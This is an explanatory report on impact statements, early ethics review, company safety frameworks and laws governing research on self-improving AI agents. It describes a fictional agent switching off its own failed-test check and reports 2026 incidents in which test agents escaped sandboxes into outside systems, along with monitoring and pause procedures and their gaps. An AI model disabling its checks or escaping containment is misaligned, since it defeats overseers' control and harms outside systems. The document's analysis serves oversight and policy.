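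Jessica Hullman, who helped analyze the 2020 statements, proposed instead in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) that authors discuss impact alongside related work and cite existing critical research, adding their own views only where that research leaves a gap. Machine learning researchers already know how to review literature, and they expect reviewers to object if they miss an important paper. They also often write about related work early, when they could still change the project, though Hullman is less convinced that this timing would make much difference.

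One reader objected that authors would rush to cite any critical paper before the deadline, even a bad one, and that a few early papers would keep being cited long after better work had appeared. Hullman thinks an experiment could show whether the idea works, but none seems to have been published. For self-improving agents, citations would work for risks shared by a whole subfield, but not for describing what one team's agent did in its own experiment.

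*Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues, 2023) is addressed to AI ethics researchers, who often assume that their own work can only do good. It recommends four separate discussions: how the researchers' backgrounds shaped the work, which ethical problems they dealt with during it, what limits their methods have, and what harm could follow when others use the results. For a self-improving agent, separating these discussions would make it harder for authors to present a sandbox as protection against harm after release.

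Olteanu and colleagues also suggest considering possible harms separately from remedies, because authors may otherwise concentrate on the harms they know how to reduce. This is good advice for research on self-improvement, because some of the most serious risks have no reliable remedy. Olteanu and colleagues support their proposal with argument rather than tests, and they concede in their own impact statement that too many requirements could overwhelm researchers and discourage them from engaging with the task.

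### Seven questions to answer

None of these proposals deals specifically with agents that change themselves. Yang lists decisions that the designers of such an agent have to make, including what may change, who evaluates the changes and when a person must approve them. Readers need to know what the designers decided. Together with the failures that researchers have seen in experiments, this suggests seven questions for an impact statement:

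1. What can the agent change about itself, and what can't it change?
2. Who or what decides which changes to keep?
3. What unwanted behavior did the team see, and how did it look for it?
4. What would probably happen with a stronger model or more computing power?
5. What does the paper add to methods that are already public?
6. What is the team releasing?
7. What result would have made the team stop?

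A useful impact statement would cover the parts of the system that the agent can't change as well as the parts it can. Yang proposes, but has not built, a design in which the agent can't write to its permissions, the evaluator's rules, the audit records or the shutdown mechanism. An author could report which of these the agent was able to edit. If it could edit its own logs, for example, clean logs are weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Readers also need to know whether a person approved changes before the program kept them or only looked at them afterward.

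"We saw no unwanted behavior" could mean that the team read every change or that nobody looked. Even if a team carefully reads 30 randomly chosen changes and finds no tampering, it can be fairly confident only that fewer than about one in ten of all changes involve tampering. If a fraction p of all changes do, the chance of finding none in the sample is about (1 − p)³⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 9.5%. If the team's method misses a quarter of bad changes, as the automatic auditor in Wang, Zhang and Shao's study did, the 9.5% limit rises to about 13%.

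A team can measure part of the effect of a stronger model by running the finished scaffold with a second, more capable model, repeating its safety tests, and seeing whether the results get better or worse. The effect of more computing power is harder to measure if the team has already spent its budget, and "we don't know" is an acceptable answer.

Authors often argue that their method adds little risk because similar ones already exist. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe one such case in *ESR*. Researchers at Stanford University wanted to build AI models that interpret satellite and other remote images for environmental work. They acknowledged that authoritarian governments could use the models for surveillance, but argued that such governments could already collect the data to train their own. Reviewers pointed out that this argument assumed those governments would prefer other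 data. In a self-improvement paper, authors who make the same argument should therefore name the public method they mean and explain how their own differs in cost, ability or ease of use.

The answer about release should cover the improved agents and the logs as well as the code, because each is useful to different people. The stopping rule is convincing only if the team wrote it down before the run. Otherwise the team can choose a limit that it already knows the agent never crossed. Researchers in some fields pre-register their studies, which means they publish their plans before they collect data. *Thorny Roses* (2023) suggests checking a project for possible misuse at that stage, and a team could include its stopping rule in the pre-registration.

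### A vague statement and a specific one

Consider again the invented university team whose coding agent rewrites its own scaffold over 60 versions. Two of those versions switched off a check that records failed tests. The team could write this:

> We aim to make software development more efficient. Self-improving agents could behave unexpectedly or be misused to cause harm. We ran all experiments in a sandbox, and we encourage practitioners to use our method responsibly and with appropriate human oversight.

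All of this is true, but the team could paste it into almost any paper on self-improving coding agents. A reader would not learn that the agent had disabled one of its own checks. The team could instead write the following, in which all the figures are fictional:

> The agent can edit its scaffold (its prompts, tools and control code), including the check that records failed tests. It cannot edit the benchmark or the program that selects versions by their benchmark scores. We read all 60 changes and discarded the two that switched off the check. The final version refused 176 of 200 harmful coding requests, compared with 192 for the first. With a stronger model, the final scaffold found 18 of 40 planted security flaws, compared with 10 for the original, so it could also help attackers. Similar agents are public, but ours needs a third of their computing power, which makes misuse and automated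 AI research cheaper. We are releasing the scaffold, with its sandbox on by default, and the full logs. Before starting, we agreed to stop if any version reached an outside computer or refused fewer than 160 of the harmful requests. Neither happened. We did not test runs longer than 60 versions.

| Line | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| "The agent can edit its prompts…" | The agent could reach one of its own safeguards. Anyone who reuses the scaffold should move that check to a place the agent can't edit. |
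| "Benchmark scores decide…" | The loop does not select for anything the benchmark leaves out, such as safety. |
| "We read all 60 changes." | The team looked at every version and not just a sample, though it could still have missed something. |
| "Two switched off the check…" | The problem occurred in about 3% of versions. In a longer run that nobody inspected, such a version could survive. |
| "The final version refused…" | Refusals fell from 96% to 88%. With 200 requests, a fall of that size is unlikely to be chance. |
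| "With a stronger model…" | The scaffold may help people find flaws to exploit. With only 40 flaws in the test, the difference could still be luck. |
| "Similar agents are public…" | The main new risk is lower cost, which lets more people run such agents and run them for longer. |
| "We are releasing…" | Careless users get some protection, and other researchers can search the logs for problems the team missed. An attacker can still turn the sandbox off. |
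| "Before starting…" and "Neither happened." | The team set its limits in advance, and readers can judge whether 160 refusals was strict enough. |
| "We did not test…" | Refusals might keep falling in a longer run. |

The specific statement is about 150 words long, shorter than the average NeurIPS statement from 2020. Much of it comes from records the team needs for the paper anyway, but the tests for refusals and security flaws would take extra work.

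A specific statement can still mislead. The team chose the 200 requests, and an easier set would have made the agent look safer. Precise numbers may also give readers more confidence than the tests justify, so the paper should explain how the team chose the requests and planted the flaws.

### Is the end of a project too late?

A team may write its statement too late to make the choices that would have improved it. Before the first run, the invented team could have put its test-recording check out of the agent's reach, and it had to set its stopping rule. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) argued that researchers should evaluate the impact of their work before they start a project, and warned that a statement could otherwise become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research.

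The evidence from ICLR fits this argument, since most researchers whose papers were rejected did not change the methods that reviewers had raised ethical concerns about. Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences require a short ethics submission early in a project, before authors can submit the full paper, and that authors tell the next conference, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags. In most of the 25 review histories they read, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so a new set of reviewers could easily overlook it. Neither proposal has been tested yet.

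Stanford University has tried early review. In 2020, a group of faculty set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), a panel that looks for risks to society rather than to study participants. Researchers who apply for a grant from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, can't receive the money until they complete the review.

Applicants submit an ESR statement with their proposal, describing risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then state principles that researchers in their field should follow and explain which design decisions put those principles into practice. They are instructed to imagine that somebody else builds on the work or that a company outside their control copies it.

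The institute first selects the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panelists, one who knows the field and one with a different perspective, then read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals, recommends some for funding and asks other applicants to respond to its feedback. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

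The question about design decisions came from experience with early statements, in which applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Authors can combine this lesson with the advice from Olteanu and colleagues by first listing the harms, including those they can't reduce, and then explaining what they have done about each one.

In one case, a team planned a device to detect stress at work. The team recognized that oppressive employers could use the device for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. After the panel asked for more, the team committed to explaining its privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. An early review of a self-improving agent could similarly turn a promise of "appropriate oversight" into a commitment to read every change.

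### What the evaluations of early review show

In its first year, the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. The panel asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the smaller ones, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, panelists raised at least one issue that the applicants had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues, who created the review, surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 smaller projects, and 23 answered. All 23 were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if required. Of the 23, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. *Ethics and society review*, the journal version of the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for this share.

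The interviews suggest more modest effects. Of 16 researchers, four could name concrete changes, including one who was reorganizing the project around privacy. Six expected the review to influence their work later, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher might have made a change, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected. Even a review before funding can therefore come too late for part of a project.

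These figures rely on researchers' accounts of their own work, and the study had no comparison group of similar projects that skipped the review. Some researchers also applied for the grant because it included an ethics review, so they may have been unusually receptive. The results are encouraging, and they concern actual research plans, which studies of published statements can't cover. But the results don't show that the projects caused less harm.

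The program has since grown. Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Early participants asked for more guidance and examples, and the statement template now includes common questions, such as what could go wrong if a tool malfunctions. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, proposals still go through an ethics and society review. However, no later study seems to compare reviewed projects with similar unreviewed ones.

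One project in that response posed a risk similar to the misuse of a self-improving agent. Researchers wanted to build a tool to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realized while writing their statement that somebody could use it to design poisons. They planned to publicize its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged stronger measures, so the researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. The ESR then developed its own framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

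It is less clear how well the ESR would handle loss of control. The most common risks in its reviews were bias (in 80% of the institute's projects), misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). Stanford HAI lists four other common risks, none of which is an AI system that people can no longer correct. Panelists can raise only the problems they think of, so a panel for self-improving agents would need someone who knows how such agents have failed.

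### Cost, box-ticking and false reassurance

Early review takes time from both applicants and panelists. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review limits this by reviewing only proposals that have already passed the scientific review, and it allows one to two weeks for the exchange with researchers. Interviewees were content with a statement of about a page, but nearly all said that a much more demanding process would keep them from taking part. For larger funders, Stanford HAI suggests adding one or two people to an existing review panel instead of creating a separate one. Early review can work on a large scale, since the European Union's Horizon 2020 program reviewed the ethics of every proposal it considered funding, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes.

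A review tied to grant funding will miss teams that don't need a grant. A full run of one recent self-improving agent cost about $13,000, which some laboratories could pay from general funds. For researchers without access to a formal review, *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) suggests inviting someone outside the project to ask questions and point out problems. This costs very little, but unlike a grant reviewer, that person can't withhold funding if the answers are poor.

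Researchers may also learn to write whatever gets their work approved. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. They propose keeping the early review and adding another after the research. A second review would suit research on self-improving agents, because a panel could compare the plan with what the agent did. The seven questions above also make empty answers easier to spot, since a reader can check whether a team that reports no tampering explains how it looked for any.

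The objection about false reassurance is harder to answer. In the Stanford survey, 73% of respondents thought the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely. That is useful to researchers, but a project can avoid criticism and still do harm. The ESR supports projects when it considers their plans for reducing harm appropriate, but it does not certify them as free of risk. Readers who see only that a project passed may think it does.

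Approval is especially easy to overrate when an agent modifies itself, because a panel that approves the first version has not seen the sixtieth. The ESR is designed to revisit each project with the researchers' annual report, but an agent could go through 60 versions long before then. A panel could instead ask the team to commit to limits that apply to every version, such as a list of parts the agent may never edit and a minimum refusal rate below which the run stops.

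## What rules apply to self-improvement research inside AI companies?

Self-improvement research inside AI companies falls mainly under policies the companies write themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined how much AI must speed up or automate AI research before they take extra precautions, and each decides for itself whether it has reached that point. Laws in California and the European Union add some duties, but as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the main proposals to regulate the most advanced models.

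### Why conference norms miss much of this work

NeurIPS and ICML can ask about impact only when somebody submits a paper. A company can train a model, use it to help build the next one and sell both without submitting anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats use inside major AI companies as the most likely near-term setting for serious sabotage by AI. A model that a company relies on heavily could influence the training of its successors and tamper with the evidence about their safety.

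Several start-ups now exist to pursue RSI, and Conitzer names Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Recursive says its goal is "safe, self-improving superintelligence." These companies may publish papers to attract staff or investors, but conferences cannot require impact statements for work they keep private.

### How companies define automated AI research

The table gives each company's thresholds in simplified form. The Google DeepMind entries come from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

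| Company | AI that speeds up research | AI that automates research | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Expands logging, security and outside review |
| OpenAI | "High": every researcher gains the equivalent of a skilled mid-career engineer | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | High: stronger security. Critical: halts development until it has specified safeguards |
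| Google DeepMind | AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of company policies, but some companies' conditions are much stricter than others'.

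Anthropic's doubling test is demanding. It requires two years' progress in one year, measured against the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the year's gain would be 81-fold (9²). Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace, because twice the research effort doesn't guarantee twice the progress.

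Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize." Under the July version, steady or slowing progress does not meet the doubling test, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The company argues that other obstacles could keep canceling out the speedup from AI, so there would be little reason to expect an explosion. This argument is sensible if the only worry is runaway progress, but AI could take over most of the research, and people could lose track of it, without any doubling.

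METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. This is just under the threshold of 2, and the margin of error extends well past it. The estimate isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the test also depends on what caused the speedup and whether it will continue.

Crossing the threshold would not automatically stop development at Anthropic. The company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development, have AI search them for problems, and publish its findings after at least one outside expert has reviewed them. It recommends much stricter standards for the whole industry. For example, a developer should be able to show that even an employee with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic won't commit to meeting these standards unless other developers do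 too, because it thinks that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead is gone. If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. In a close race against a careless rival, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the February rewrite of the policy broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did.

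On paper, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is stricter, because it requires the company to halt development at the Critical level. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the halt would come too late. At five times the 2024 speed, AI would make almost three years' worth of progress in the seven months before the test was met. The essay also points out that OpenAI doesn't define "several months" or say how to compare one generation of models with another. It suggests that an independent body should call a halt once AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. The objection about timing is weaker if OpenAI can recognize a superhuman research agent early, but that would require a good test for one.

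OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time any of its models had reached that level. The framework prescribes the same halt for cybersecurity as for self-improvement. OpenAI paused many Astra workloads but let others continue once they met its new security standards, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A Critical rating for self-improvement might likewise lead to a partial pause.

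The rules may also change before then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was replacing the framework because it no longer suited the company's systems. The 2025 version had loosened an earlier rule by allowing OpenAI to consider whether a rival had already released a similarly risky model (Fortune, 2025).

### System cards compared with impact statements

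Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model. This is a report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover its models and safeguards together.

| | Impact statement | System card | Anthropic Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | The paper's authors | The company that built the model | The company's own experts |
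| When does it appear? | With the paper | With the model's release | Every three to six months |
| What is the evidence? | Mostly the authors' reasoning | Tests of the model, some by outsiders | Tests, safeguards and an argument about overall risk |
| Who can object before a decision? | Reviewers, who can affect acceptance | Staff and any outsiders the company invites | Staff, the board and sometimes outside reviewers |

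A system card usually contains much more evidence than an impact statement, but outsiders have less power over the result. A reviewer can lower a paper's score, while no outside reviewer decides whether a company may release a model. The company also chooses which tests outsiders run. According to the essay on OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluator had tested.

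A report published at a model's release comes too late if staff have already been using the model for months. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly solve this problem. They must cover any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from automated research than earlier models did, including every model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

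Anthropic must get a full outside review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the report's public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the company's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements, but they can't block a model. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous.

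Staff may notice problems that outsiders can't see. Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations of the policy anonymously, and promises not to use employment agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Employees can also resign. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and wrote in a post quoted by Conitzer that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence."

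In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for outside review with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI safety or how models work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that the four firms can get access to source code, training data and unreleased models, depending on what each assessment needs. This is far more than a conference reviewer sees.

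The terms for embedding evaluators at OpenAI still leave the company with considerable control, as Mowshowitz shows in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess, among other things, whether training rewards models for subverting safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

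### Harm before publication

In 2026, several companies were still testing their models when the models broke into real outside systems. A system card published at release or an impact statement in a finished paper would have come too late to prevent these incidents.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. They were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the test environment to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* (2026). Constantin adds that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

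After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic found that its own models had entered real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents by September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued their tasks. Anthropic judged this reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

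These incidents show that a team can be wrong about whether its sandbox is sealed, but they happened in cybersecurity tests, so they don't show how often self-improving agents would escape. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI cut back the connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging. It then had its own agents attack the remaining services, and they found weaknesses in almost every one. An author who writes that an agent ran in an isolated environment should therefore say whether anyone tested the isolation.

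### OpenAI's pauses and safety reviews

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% extra computing power for the activity it monitors. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. An agent that acts in seconds could therefore keep running for up to an hour after the first warning sign.

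These changes did not prevent another escape. In September, an agent that was supposed to be training without internet access reached an outside company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. When it resumed, it cut off live internet access during training, although access helps models learn to browse the web.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the process that followed. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because that is when it is least sure of the model's goals. It relies more on alignment as the model gains access to the outside world. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though somebody still has to notice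 the problem and give the order.

OpenAI also wants developers to prepare safety documents before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes that these cover technical safeguards, day-to-day practices and investigations of past incidents. The company calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star," because AI is harder to assess than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Each new level of ability can bring behavior nobody has seen before.

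These reviews happen early enough to change or stop a project, but they are less independent than Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. OpenAI writes the safety case, judges it and bears the commercial cost of a delay. Its internal safety group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them, but neither is guaranteed to examine any particular decision.

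Even an honest reviewer may find it hard to reject a superhuman AI's argument that its successor is safe. Conitzer compares the problem to a judge who hesitates to grant bail after a computer labels the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, researchers may find it even harder to disagree with a superhuman AI.

### Withholding results and sharing them

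Companies sometimes have good reason to withhold a result. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) doesn't name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies told the US government first. They see no immediate threat to the public and plan to move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards by mid-2027. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid.

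The case for withholding is strong here because anyone can begin switching to the newer standards without knowing how the weaknesses work, and a public agency has confirmed that the companies are not exaggerating. The need for secrecy should also shrink as more systems switch.

The argument applies only partly to self-improvement. A better method for training AI stays useful to competitors however long its discoverer waits to publish it, and there is no equivalent of a new encryption standard that would make publishing it safe. A company could therefore justify keeping such a method secret indefinitely. But governments and other developers still need to know how fast models are improving, how much of the research AI does and what has gone wrong.

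Both companies have argued for sharing this kind of information. In December 2025, OpenAI said RSI could be dangerous if researchers don't share what they know about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI proposed international standards that would include common measures of progress toward RSI, rules for when a change must trigger immediate human review, and procedures for reporting incidents (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI*, 2026).

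Outsiders need to be able to check the figures that AI companies publish. OpenAI has released a record of its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

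Secrecy also makes restraint harder. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable safety standards. If companies disclosed their pauses, safeguards and incidents in a form outsiders could check, each would have less reason to assume its rivals were neglecting safety.

Anthropic's policy on redacting its Risk Reports is a reasonable model for papers. The company may redact text for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading. But it must disclose that each redaction exists, and it tries to give a brief reason for it. Authors who withhold part of a self-improvement method could likewise say in one sentence that they did so and why.

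### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

It is disputed how far the Act applies to research inside companies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in which agents broke into other systems. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. The companies had meant to keep the tests inside a sandbox, so it is unclear whether an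 accident counts as real-world testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

If the exemption is broad, it might protect a company that uses a powerful model only to develop the next one, for as long as the company keeps the first model off the market.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) deals more directly with internal use. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send California summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer counts as large only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A start-up could therefore pursue RSI without meeting either condition. OpenAI explains how it complies with the California and European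 rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), and notes that its *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control," ITPro reports. OpenAI has agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under an accord with the White House. The White House directed AI companies to secure their systems after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some US government sites, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* (2026).

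In Congress, members have put forward three major proposals that would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would give the regulator this power without setting binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A rule that applied only at release would not stop a company from using the model to build a successor.
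- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow. It comes closest to regulating self-improvement as it happens, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The companies' own proposals differ on how much power governments should have. OpenAI says that its international standards should not become a system of licensing or pre-release approval. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control even of a fully aligned system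 if they could no longer understand it. Their proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. A ban on recursive self-improvement would need a definition clear enough for a court to apply. A definition that covered any AI that helps to build better AI would prohibit much of what the leading companies already do. If the ban covered only full automation, a company could comply by having a person approve each step, even if that person no longer understood what the AI was doing.
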